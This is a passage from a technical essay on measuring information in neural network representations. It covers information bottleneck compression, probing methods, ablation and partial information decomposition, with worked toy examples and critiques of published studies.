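| −3 | −1 | −0.990 | −1.000 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.929 | −1.000 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.572 | −0.989 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.336 | 0.885 |

With 30 bins between −1 and 1, the four activations fall in different bins when w = 0.5, and the binned information is 2 bits. When w = 2, three of them share the lowest bin, and the binned information drops to 0.81 bits. This equals the entropy of the label, so the unit looks perfectly compressed. But the activations for inputs −3 and −1 still differ by about four millionths, and the exact mutual information is still 2 bits. At w = 0, all four activations are equal and the binned information is zero, so as w grows it first rises and then falls, as in the two phases.

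### Clusters in an injective network

Goldfeld and colleagues added a small random number to the output of every hidden unit so that training could change I(X;Z). For a single unit, I(X;Z) is then roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that remain distinguishable despite the noise. The noise barely affected the accuracy of a handwritten-digit classifier, which made an average of 51 errors on the validation images with noise of standard deviation 0.1, compared with 50 without noise.

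They then trained a noisy version of the original tanh network. In its fifth layer, information about the input began to fall around epoch 80, when the representations of inputs with the same label started to cluster. It fell further as the saturating units pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the available range. Constraining the weights so that the units didn't saturate removed both the clusters and the compression. The network without compression was slightly more accurate on test data, at 98% against 97%, and its test loss didn't rise late in training, whereas the other network's did. The comparison is small, but it is evidence against the claim that good generalisation requires compression.

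Saturation isn't the only cause of clustering, since a network with no nonlinearity also formed clusters and compressed, with 89% accuracy. But with too much noise, inputs with the same label were hard to tell apart from the beginning, so tighter clusters hardly reduced the measured information.

This clustering is compatible with injectivity because representations can be close together without coinciding. Goldfeld and colleagues found both in their digit classifier. Throughout training, almost all of 10,000 images had a unique activation pattern, even when the researchers recorded only whether each activation was above zero. After a single epoch, the distances between images of the same digit in the last two layers were already mostly smaller than the distances between images of different digits.

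Whether binning shows compression depends partly on the width of the layer. Two clustered inputs can easily share all their bins in a layer with three units, but in a layer with 128 units, they get different binned codes if a bin boundary separates them in even one unit. This helps explain why binning showed compression in the small network but almost none across whole layers of the digit classifier, even though most individual units in its third layer did compress.

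With exact arithmetic, transformers are almost surely injective too, so anyone who claims that training makes a transformer discard information needs to specify a resolution, such as a bin width, a noise level or a decoder of limited ability. The claim can be true at that resolution even if all prompts could still be told apart with enough precision.

### Replacing compression with synergy

In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) changed the objective to try to avoid the infinite values. Their theory favours synergy, which is information available only from several input properties together, as in XOR. Instead of penalising I(X;Z), it penalises information about the output that is available from one input property alone, or from all the others without it. They give extra weight to outputs that agree with the correct label.

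With binning, Westphal and colleagues found a compression phase for five activation functions, whereas the standard objective showed one only for tanh. But their results also depend on the estimator. When they used kernel density estimation, which fits a smooth distribution to the data, their image classifiers (ResNets) showed no interpretable pattern. With a third estimator, based on Gaussian distributions, neither the ResNets nor the language model BERT showed one. Westphal and colleagues still regard the results across estimators as strong support, mostly because the smaller networks behaved more consistently.

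The new penalty also involves only a network's inputs and outputs. If a network always predicts the right label, the penalty depends entirely on the task, so two such networks get the same value even if only one of them keeps the colour in every hidden layer. The theory may still be useful for studying how outputs depend on combinations of inputs, but it can't replace a measurement of what the hidden layers discard.

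### Compression in large language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, looked for the two phases in language models. Ordinary binning needs too much memory for models of this size, so they used the soft-entropy estimator, which Conklin had introduced in earlier work:

1. Rescale each activation vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Choose 100 reference directions at random, and compute the cosine between the vector and each of them.
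3. Convert the 100 cosines into positive weights that add up to 1, with the nearest directions getting the largest weights. The researchers calibrate how sharply the weights favour near directions, so that models with vectors of different sizes are comparable.
4. Average the weights over all the vectors in a layer, compute the entropy of the result, and divide by log 100. Averaging over the layers gives a number between 0 and 1 for the whole model.
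5. To estimate I(X;Z), repeat this separately for the vectors that belong to each value of X, and subtract the average of these entropies from the overall entropy.

Here X is the token at the current position, and Y is the next token. For a wider context, Conklin and colleagues used sequences of two, three or four tokens on each side. They computed the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z), which they call optimality, on 10,000 text samples from C4, a large crawl of the web. In the example with shape and colour, a representation that keeps only the shape has an optimality of 1, and one that keeps both properties has 0.5.

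The study concentrated on OLMo2, a family of models with published checkpoints from throughout training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the next token first increased. In a second phase, which started as the model's loss began to level off, information about the current token decreased while information about the next token barely changed. With three or four tokens of context, both quantities fell in the second phase, perhaps because the text before and after a given point is so similar in kind that a model can hardly compress one without the other. The two phases also appeared with other text and with 50 reference directions.

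The 32-billion-parameter version behaved similarly, but the 1-billion version fluctuated after the first phase and slowly moved away from the supposed optimum. A 1.7-billion-parameter model from another family, SmolLM2, also did not approach it, and smaller SmolLM2 models compressed very little. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough parameters for the complexity of its data.

The Pythia family showed the reverse. Its 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed, while its 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Both had seen about 300 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the 4 trillion used for the smallest OLMo2. The researchers attribute the reversal to the larger Pythia being undertrained and the smaller one having less data to compress. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and comparing so few models can't separate the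 effect of size from the effect of data.

### Compression and performance

Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 models from six families on six benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. These are the rank correlations with average performance:

| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
| Information about the next token | 0.08 |
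| Optimality | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Preference information is the mutual information between a model's representations and a label for whether human raters preferred or rejected an answer. The researchers estimated it from 10,000 samples of a separate dataset, Tulu. It was the best predictor of average performance, and it predicted instruction following (0.39), which optimality didn't (0.07). Further training on instructions and preferences consistently raised preference information in the Llama models, but in the Gemma family it did so only for Gemma 3.

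The preferred answers in Tulu are often more relevant or more correct, as Conklin and colleagues acknowledge. A model with high preference information may therefore just be good at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, which would help on almost any benchmark. The comparison also uses finished models that differ in age, data and training method, and models from the same family aren't independent cases. The results show that these measurements can help predict performance, but they don't show that compression improves it.

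The measurements also can't fully support the title's claim that learning is forgetting. When X is only the current token, two passages that end in "bank" count as the same input. If a model gets better at using the preceding words to separate riverbanks from financial banks, its states for "bank" spread out, and I(X;Z) can fall even though the model hasn't forgotten anything. In better-performing models, a smaller share of the information was in fact about the current token, and a larger share was about the few tokens before it. The decline with three and four tokens suggests that this shift isn't the whole explanation, but the measurements leave out most of the 512-token context.

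The estimator also ignores vector lengths, and 100 reference directions give only a coarse description of a space with thousands of dimensions. Conklin and colleagues note that comparing directions is standard practice and that some work finds length mostly encodes word frequency. Still, the estimator measures how states cluster by direction, so its value can be low even when someone could recover the entire prompt from a state.

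The claim that models approach optimal compression depends on a further simplification. Conklin and colleagues used the line I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) in place of the true bottleneck curve, which was infeasible to calculate for the larger vocabularies. They note that the true curve is generally below this line. Suppose that the target in the shape example equals the shape only 90% of the time and is the opposite shape otherwise. The most compressed layer that keeps everything relevant to the target still has to keep the whole bit about shape, which provides only 0.53 bits about the target. Its ratio is therefore 0.53, even though no layer could predict as well with less information about the input.

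The line may also not be an upper limit when X is a short piece of the context. The data processing inequality guarantees I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Z) only if Z gets all its information about Y through X, but a transformer's state can also contain information about the next token from much earlier words. OLMo2 7B moved towards the line, so its states came to hold more information about what follows relative to their information about the current token, but it is unknown how close they are to the best possible code.

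## Information that is present, readable and used

Someone who says that a network represents a property may mean any of three things:

- The property is present, meaning that the representation has information about it.
- The property is readable, meaning that a reader with limited abilities can extract it.
- The property is used, meaning that the network's later layers rely on it to compute the output.

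Later layers can use information only if it is present in a form they can read. Information can be present but unreadable, or readable but unused.

### Usable information

Whether information is readable depends on the reader, so a measure of it has to specify one. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, do this with a set V of decoders that the reader may choose from. Each decoder f takes a representation z and assigns a probability to every possible value of a property Y. Its log loss is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the true value, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 0 bits for certainty. Let H_V(Y|Z) be the lowest average log loss that any decoder in V can reach when it sees Z, and H_V(Y) the lowest that it can reach without seeing Z. Usable information is the difference:

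I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

If the set of decoders V contains every possible decoder, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, usable information equals R² times the variance of Y, apart from a constant factor. The R² scores that Spiridonov and colleagues measured in image classifiers are therefore a form of usable information for a linear decoder.

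The earlier network with two units shows how far the two quantities can differ. Unit 1 outputs the shape and unit 2 outputs shape XOR colour, so the layer has 1 bit of information about colour. Let V be the set of logistic probes, which compute a weighted sum s = w1u1 + w2u2 + b and convert it into a probability of blue, 1/(1 + e^−s). The four pictures get these scores:

| Picture | u1 | u2 | Score |
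|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 0 | 0 | b |
| Red circle | 1 | 1 | w1 + w2 + b |
| Blue square | 0 | 1 | w2 + b |
| Blue circle | 1 | 0 | w1 + b |

For any weights, the red pictures and the blue pictures have the same average score. The log loss is a convex function of the score, so replacing both scores within a colour by their average never increases the loss. The best probe therefore gives all four pictures the same score, and since half of them are blue, the best such score is 0. With that score, the probe always assigns a probability of 1/2 to blue and has a loss of 1 bit, the same as without seeing the layer. So the usable information about colour is 0 bits.

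The score u1 + u2 − 0.5 is positive for both blue pictures and negative for the red square, so its accuracy on the four pictures is 75%. But its average log loss is 1.13 bits, which is worse than guessing, because it assigns a high probability to the wrong answer for the red circle.

Suppose we now add a layer with two ReLU units, r1 = max(0, u1 + u2) and r2 = max(0, u1 + u2 − 1). The value of r1 − 2r2 is 1 for both blue pictures and 0 for both red ones. A logistic probe on this layer can get arbitrarily close to zero loss with large enough weights, so the usable information about colour rises from 0 bits to 1. But the total information about the picture falls from 2 bits to 1.5, because the blue square and the blue circle now produce the same activations.

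This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, which limits what unrestricted decoders can extract. The mutual information with colour is 1 bit both before and after the new layer. A logistic probe on the new layer is equivalent to a larger probe on the old layer, with the ReLU units as its first step. Usable information can grow from layer to layer, but it can't exceed mutual information as long as V includes every fixed guess about Y.

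Xu and colleagues illustrate usable information with decryption. If the public key is known, an encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with any label, because unlimited computation could turn either into the other. But a program that processes ordinary language can predict almost nothing about the label from the encrypted version, so decrypting the message creates usable information.

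### How strong a probe should be

Researchers who train probes disagree about how to choose V. Much of the dispute concerns probes that take a language model's representation of a word in a sentence and predict the word's part of speech, such as noun or verb.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a probe might learn the task by itself. If a representation is lossless, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. They therefore created a control task in which each word in the vocabulary has the same random tag in every sentence. The tags follow no rule, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random tags.

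They tested this on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model that gives a word different vectors in different sentences. A linear probe predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, a common training method that randomly turns off units, did not reliably improve selectivity.

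Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Probes may be more accurate on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to read there.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for using the strongest probe available. If T is the tag, R the representation and H_q(T|R) the probe's average log loss, then

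I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

The gap between the two sides is the probe's estimation error, so a better probe gives a tighter bound. If probing is meant to estimate mutual information, learning the task is no different from finding the information in the representation. They also object to penalising memorisation, because it is part of knowing a language. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes by selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising.

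However, Pimentel and colleagues' argument makes the estimate itself rather uninteresting. They accept that an injective model's representations have exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does, and they conclude that a perfect probe would reveal something about the language but nothing about the network.

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, with fastText vectors, which ignore the surrounding sentence. BERT provided more information about parts of speech than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In English, the tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the probes left 0.23 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. In Turkish, BERT appeared to provide 0.13 bits less than fastText. It must actually provide at least as much, because its representation also determines which word it came from, but the probe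 couldn't learn to extract all the information from a finite training set. They recommend that future work measure how easily information can be extracted, but they don't define a measure.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed one. Suppose that Alice has the representations and the tags, and Bob has only the representations. Their measure is the number of bits that Alice needs to send Bob all the tags. A good probe shortens the message, but Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message must also cover the cost of giving it to him. There are two ways to count this cost. The variational code includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. The online code works without sending any weights:

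1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags without using a probe.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the tags sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block of tags.
4. They repeat this with larger and larger blocks until Bob has all the tags.

A probe that learns from few examples keeps the message short. These are the results for ELMo with the online code, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

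| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, which doesn't use the surrounding sentence, the real tags took far fewer bits to send than the random ones because the probe could learn them from fewer examples. The probe was more accurate on the random tags, however, so accuracy alone would suggest that this layer represents them better. The variational code gave similar results, and the description lengths changed little when Voita and Titov varied the probe's size.

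The strongest probe gives the best estimate of whether information is present, while description length measures how hard it is to learn to read that information. Usable information falls between the two, because it limits which decoders are allowed but doesn't count the difficulty of learning one. In the two-unit network, a probe with a hidden layer could extract the full bit about colour from the original layer, but it would have to learn the XOR first.

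Selectivity is harder to interpret because it depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested three kinds of probe on random tags, and all did much worse when the representations came from a randomly initialised model. This shouldn't have happened if the control task measured only the probe's ability to memorise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. But selectivity can also rise because a word's identity is harder to read from the representation, which makes random tags harder to learn even if the real tags are no easier to extract.

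### Reading an image from a yes-or-no answer

*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple, 2026) compared how much a linear probe can read at different points in the same model. The researchers showed three vision-language models computer-generated scenes with 3 to 10 objects and asked for one-word answers to questions like "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" The answer needs only one bit, so a perfect information bottleneck would discard nearly everything else about the scene.

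The researchers trained probes on three kinds of data from the moment when the model produces its answer:

- The residual stream is the vector that each block of a transformer updates in turn. They used the layer where the probe worked best.
- The tuned lens is a learned linear conversion that turns the residual stream after any layer into a provisional prediction of the next token. They recorded the scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer.
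- The logits are the final scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. They used either the top two, which are "yes" and "no", or larger sets.

For LLaVA-7B, one of the models, linear probes gave these results when the object was in the picture. The first four columns show accuracy, and the last shows the average error in the number of other objects.

| Read from | Colour | Shape | Material | Size | Error in number |
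|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Residual stream | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Tuned lens | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 1.19 |
| Top 2 logits | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 1.78 |
| Top logits, two per layer | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1.17 |

The last row uses exactly as many numbers as the tuned-lens row, and the probes did about as well or better on the last row. Results were broadly similar for the other two models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-3.2-11B.

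Part of this information may not come from the image. Every question named the object's shape, so a probe could score 1.00 on shape by recovering a word from the question. The other attributes are a better test, because 84% of the questions mentioned at most one of colour, material and size. Fedzechkina and colleagues tested mentioned and unmentioned attributes separately. They could decode both from the larger sets of logits, but decoded the mentioned ones more accurately.

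Another test used ordinary photographs to check whether a probe could detect that a person was present when the question was about something else. For LLaVA, the probe's accuracy was 0.94 from the residual stream, 0.71 from the tuned lens, 0.84 from the larger set of logits and 0.50 (chance) from the top two logits.

Some of their descriptions overstate their results. They call the decoding of background attributes from the residual stream nearly perfect, but for the colours, shapes, materials and sizes of the other objects, accuracy was between 0.56 and 0.87, with chance at 0.50. They also report that noise or blur in an image, which often changes the model's answer, can be detected with high accuracy from the top two logits. In the computer-generated scenes, decoding the type of corruption from these logits was only 37–51% accurate, with chance at 33%.

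The results still show that information about irrelevant details can remain readable almost until the end of a model's computation. The probes do worse when only 20 logits are visible, as in some commercial interfaces, but they can still often identify attributes not mentioned in the question. Fedzechkina and colleagues note that probing measures whether information is available, not whether it plays a causal role, so these results don't show that the details affect the answer.

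### Removing information to test its use

An ablation can test whether a network uses particular information. Researchers silence or alter part of the network, for example by setting a unit's activation to zero, and measure how the output changes.

Suppose that the later layers of the two-unit network name the shape by reading unit 1. Silencing unit 2 then changes none of the answers, although the layer no longer has any information about colour. If the later layers name the colour instead, silencing unit 2 reduces the answers to chance. The original layer is the same in both networks, so no probe of that layer could distinguish them. (An ablation can also miss something that the network uses if the same information is available elsewhere.)

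Removing a unit is not the same as removing a property, because a property may be spread over many units, and each unit may carry several properties. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tried to remove one property at a time from BERT's representations:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the representation.
2. Project the representation so that the directions this classifier relies on disappear.
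3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no linear classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered representation to the rest of the network, and measure how well it predicts words.

Any large change to a representation may do damage, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Without any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. These are the results in per cent:

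| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

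Parts of speech clearly matter for predicting words. Phrase boundaries are also easy to read (always guessing the most common label would be right only about 59% of the time), but removing them did not harm word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may already have processed phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of removal, although six cases are too few to rule out a relationship.

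The result for grammatical relations is less informative. BERT's representation has only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 of them destroys nearly everything, and random removal was almost as harmful. The results are also harder to interpret because BERT's input included the word it was supposed to predict. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, accuracy on the phrase data was 57.7% before any removal. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. So BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly when it predicts a missing word.

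The method also removes only what a linear classifier can detect. In the two-unit network, it would remove nothing for colour, and a later layer could still compute the colour from the two units. Removing a property may also remove others correlated with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the altered network the correct labels for the removed property and retrained its final part. This restored most of the lost accuracy for parts of speech, but less for grammatical relations.

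### What a layer shares with the decision

A different approach compares the input, a layer and the decision without altering the network. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, a group that included Philippe Schyns, trained an image classifier to recognise 2,000 computer-generated faces. They then randomly varied the shape and surface texture of two of the faces and calculated

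Red(S;L;R) = I(S;L) + I(S;R) − I(S;L,R)

Here S is a detail of the face, such as the position of a point on the jaw, L is activity in a layer, and R is the output for that person. Information about S that is available from both L and R is included once in each of the first two terms and once in the third, so subtracting the third term leaves it counted once.

This formula adds little for a whole layer. If the network computes R entirely from L, then I(S;L,R) = I(S;L), and the formula reduces to I(S;R). The researchers instead applied it to separate principal components, the directions along which the layer's activity varies most. In the layer just before the output, the first six components carried information about many details of shape and texture but shared only some of it with the decision. For one face, the shape details that affected the decision were mainly around the jaw, mouth and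 forehead.

Xu, Zhan and colleagues conclude that the network uses the shared details for its decision. The measure alone can't establish that the network uses the particular component where those details appear. For example, if two units both output the shape and the later layers read only one, each unit shares 1 bit with the decision, but silencing the unread unit does not affect the decision.

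The result can be negative. In the two-unit network, let S be the colour, L the activation of unit 2, and R a decision that names the shape. Neither L nor R alone provides any information about colour, but together they determine it, so the formula gives 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 bit. The formula subtracts the synergy between L and R from the information they share, so a result of zero could mean that synergy and shared information are both absent or that they are equal.

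## Measuring redundancy and synergy among units

Williams and Beer introduced partial information decomposition in 2010 to measure redundancy and synergy separately, which Xu, Zhan and colleagues' formula can't do. It could show whether one unit in a layer carries a property, several units carry copies of it, or only a combination of units carries it, as with colour in the two-unit network.

### Splitting the information from two units

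The decomposition splits the information that two units provide about a property Y into four parts:

- R is redundant information, which a reader can get from either unit alone.
- U1 is unique information, which a reader can get from unit 1 but not from unit 2.
- U2 is the same for unit 2.
- S is synergistic information, which a reader can get only from both units together.

These parts have to add up to the ordinary mutual informations:

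I(u1;Y) = R + U1

I(u2;Y) = R + U2

I(u1,u2;Y) = R + U1 + U2 + S

In the two-unit network, the bit about shape is unique to unit 1, and the bit about colour is synergistic because unit 2 outputs shape XOR colour. These cases are easy because at least one unit provides no information about the property, so the redundancy must be zero if none of the parts is negative.

In general, three equations can't determine four unknowns. They give only the difference S − R, so one of the parts needs its own definition, and people disagree about what it should be. Williams and Beer defined redundancy by taking, for each value of Y, the smaller of the two amounts of information that the units provide about that value, and then averaging over the values.

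Critics soon found an example in which this definition counts different information as redundant, because it compares only how much information each unit provides. Suppose that unit 1 outputs the shape, unit 2 outputs the colour, and Y is the whole picture. Each unit provides 1 bit about every picture, so the definition gives R = 1, and the equations then give U1 = U2 = 0 and S = 1. But shape and colour are independent, and most people would say that each unit provides one unique bit.

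Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on the best one. No definition of redundancy can have all the properties people want, because several of them are incompatible. Some approaches allow negative parts. The example with the whole picture also shows why intuition doesn't settle the matter. One can describe Y as a pair of properties or as four categories, A, B, C and D. Information measures normally ignore such relabelling, but the four letters make it much less obvious that the units provide different information.

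The number of parts also grows rapidly with the number of units, from 4 for two units to 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and about 7.8 million for six. With three units, for example, one part is the information that a reader can get either from unit 1 or from units 2 and 3 together, but in no other way. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, call the full decomposition intractable for six or more variables.

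### Average redundancy and average vulnerability

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, avoid both problems by calculating two averages over the parts instead of the parts themselves. Let X be all n units of a layer, Xi one of them, and X₋ᵢ all the others. The average redundancy is

r̄ = Σ I(Xi;Y) / I(X;Y)

and the average vulnerability is

v̄ = Σ I(Xi;Y|X₋ᵢ) / I(X;Y)

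For a typical piece of the layer's information about Y, r̄ is the number of units that each provide it on their own, and v̄ is the number of units whose loss would make it unavailable. Both range from 0 to n.

The formula for r̄ works because I(Xi;Y) is the sum of all the parts that unit i can provide by itself. If three units can each provide the same part, adding up the mutual informations counts that part three times. I(Xi;Y|X₋ᵢ) is the sum of all the parts that disappear without unit i, so the second sum counts each part once for every unit whose removal would eliminate it. This holds for any definition of redundancy in which the parts add up to the mutual informations. For n units, the calculation requires only 2n + 1 information terms, rather than millions.

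For two units, the formulas become

r̄ = (2R + U1 + U2) / I(X;Y)

v̄ = (2S + U1 + U2) / I(X;Y)

The two averages then always add up to 2, so the second adds nothing to the first. With three or more units they can vary separately. Gutknecht and colleagues illustrate this with three codes for a single bit Y, each using three binary units:

| Code | r̄ | v̄ |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit copies Y | 3 | 0 |
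| Y is the XOR of all three units | 0 | 3 |
| Unit 1 copies Y, and the others are unrelated to it | 1 | 1 |

Now add a third unit to the toy network that repeats the shape. The layer still has 1 bit about shape and 1 bit about colour, and its units provide the following numbers of bits:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, from the unit alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Shape, given the other two units | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
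| Colour, from the unit alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour, given the other two units | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

So shape has r̄ = 2 and v̄ = 0, while colour has r̄ = 0 and v̄ = 1. In the original network, losing either unit made the colour unrecoverable. Now a reader can recover the colour by combining unit 2 with either copy of the shape, so only unit 2 is indispensable.

A fourth unit that repeats shape XOR colour would reduce v̄ for colour to 0 as well. No single unit would provide any information about colour, but the layer could lose any one unit and still provide the full bit.

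Because r̄ and v̄ are averages, they can obscure very different codes within the same layer. In an example from Gutknecht and colleagues, two units encode one bit as an XOR, and two other units both copy a second bit. With both bits as the target, r̄ and v̄ are both 1, just as they would be if each piece of information had its own unit. Measuring the two pairs separately reveals the difference, but requires knowing how to divide the layer.

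The values also depend on the choice of target Y. If Y is the whole picture, r̄ = v̄ = 1 for both the original two-unit network and a network with one unit for shape and one for colour. Only a target like colour alone distinguishes the two codes.

### Robust information in an error-correcting code

Engineers have long designed codes that protect information from damage without copying it. The Hamming (7,4) code, which Gutknecht and colleagues analyse, is an error-correcting code that turns four random message bits into seven bits. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the message, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold parity bits, which are XORs of message bits. Position 1, for example, holds the XOR of positions 3, 5 and 7.

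Let the target be the message bit in position 3. Without noise, position 3 is the only one that provides any information about this bit on its own, so r̄ = 1. If position 3 is missing, the XOR of positions 1, 5 and 7 still gives the bit, and if any other position is missing, position 3 gives it. Losing any one position therefore loses no information about the bit, so v̄ = 0.

Both averages change if noise flips each of the seven bits independently with probability ε. With a little noise, position 3 is no longer fully reliable and the parity bits help to correct it, so r̄ falls below 1. Every position now contributes something that the others can't fully replace, so v̄ rises. As ε approaches 1/2, the parity bits become useless faster than position 3 does, because using them means combining several unreliable bits. Position 3 then provides nearly all of the little information that remains,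 and both averages approach 1. Over some range of noise levels, both averages increase together.

### Five units for ten digits

Gutknecht and colleagues applied the two measures to a handwritten-digit classifier with five hidden layers. Three of those layers had five units each, so that their averages could be compared. The researchers trained the network ten times, each time from different random weights and for 10,000 epochs. It reached about 95.5% accuracy on test images.

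The network used tanh units, so with exact arithmetic almost every unit would have a different activation for each training image, and each of these layers would have r̄ = 5 and v̄ = 0 even before training. To avoid this, the researchers set eight activation levels and randomly rounded each activation to one of the two nearest levels, during both training and analysis. They treated the 60,000 training images as the whole population, so they could calculate the information terms without estimating them for unseen images.

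With the correct digit as the target, redundancy rose sharply in all three layers during the first epoch. By the end of training, the two deeper layers had higher redundancy than the first in every run, but neither had consistently higher redundancy than the other. Vulnerability fell during training in every layer and run, and stayed highest in the first layer. The main trends were the same with six or ten levels.

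More units therefore individually provided information about the digit, and less of that information depended on any particular unit. This does not by itself support the concept view, even though digits are human concepts, because people chose the digits as the labels and any successful classifier must have information about them. A unit could provide that information by responding to some unnamed mixture of strokes that is more common in 3s than in 7s.

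The researchers also trained networks with dropout in one of the five-unit layers, silencing one randomly chosen unit for each image. This cut the layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold and left accuracy essentially unchanged. Redundancy rose only moderately in the first of the three layers, so part of the extra protection may come from combinations of units, as in the Hamming code, rather than from more copies.

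### Predicting the damage from a lost unit

A unit's own share of the vulnerability is

v_i = I(Xi;Y|X₋ᵢ) / I(X;Y)

Gutknecht and colleagues tested whether v_i predicts how much test accuracy a network loses without unit i. They silenced each of the 150 units in the three layers across the ten runs, one at a time. The rank correlation between v_i and the accuracy loss was 0.72 overall, and 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83 in the first, second and third layers. They also tried five common measures of a unit's importance, such as the size of its weights and how much its activation varies, but none correlated significantly with the accuracy loss in all three layers.

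Some of this correlation has to exist, because silencing a unit removes v_i × I(X;Y) bits of information about the label that no later processing can recover. The lowest log loss achievable from the remaining units rises by exactly that amount. The damage to a trained network can be greater, because its later layers don't adapt to the missing unit. Suppose the later layers of the three-unit network name the shape by reading only unit 1. Unit 1's vulnerability for shape is zero because unit 3 has the same information, but silencing unit 1 still ruins the answers because the later layers don't use unit 3 to name the shape.

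An earlier study reached a similar result with a measure based on pairs of units. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, trained small networks with two hidden layers of ten units to copy one input bit or to compute the XOR of two. They scored each unit by its average synergy with the other units in its layer, then silenced units in order of score. Silencing the most synergistic units first harmed performance more than silencing the least synergistic first, especially in the XOR networks. Dropout raised redundancy and made the networks more robust, but the XOR networks remained sensitive to losing synergistic units.

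Gutknecht and colleagues point out that high pairwise synergy doesn't guarantee that losing a unit destroys information. In the toy network with four units, for example, each unit has 1 bit of synergy about colour with two of the other three, so its average pairwise synergy is 2/3 of a bit. But the layer can lose any one unit and keep all its information about colour. Conversely, if Y is the XOR of three independent units, every pairwise synergy is zero because no pair provides any information about Y, but losing any one of the units makes Y unrecoverable.

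### Scaling up to 2,048 units

The digit classifier is tiny, with five-unit layers just small enough for a full decomposition, so Gutknecht and colleagues also analysed an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. They trained it on small photographs of faces. It had three convolutional layers before a narrow middle layer, called the bottleneck, and three after it. Its largest layers had 2,048 units, and the target was now the input image itself.

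In a network with a 128-unit bottleneck, the layers after the bottleneck had higher redundancy than layers of the same size before it. The researchers suggest that the bottleneck loses some information, so the later layers have less to encode with the same number of units. They also compared bottlenecks of 12, 16 and 20 units, and found that wider ones ended up with higher redundancy and lower vulnerability.

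In the version with 128 units, vulnerability was practically zero in every layer throughout training. This probably has more to do with the size of the dataset than with what the network learned, and even random weights could produce it. The analysis used 100,000 training images, and identifying one of them takes only about 16.6 bits. A layer of 2,048 units with eight levels each has far more than 100,000 possible patterns, so almost every image can have patterns of its own, and removing one unit would barely affect how well the images can be told apart.

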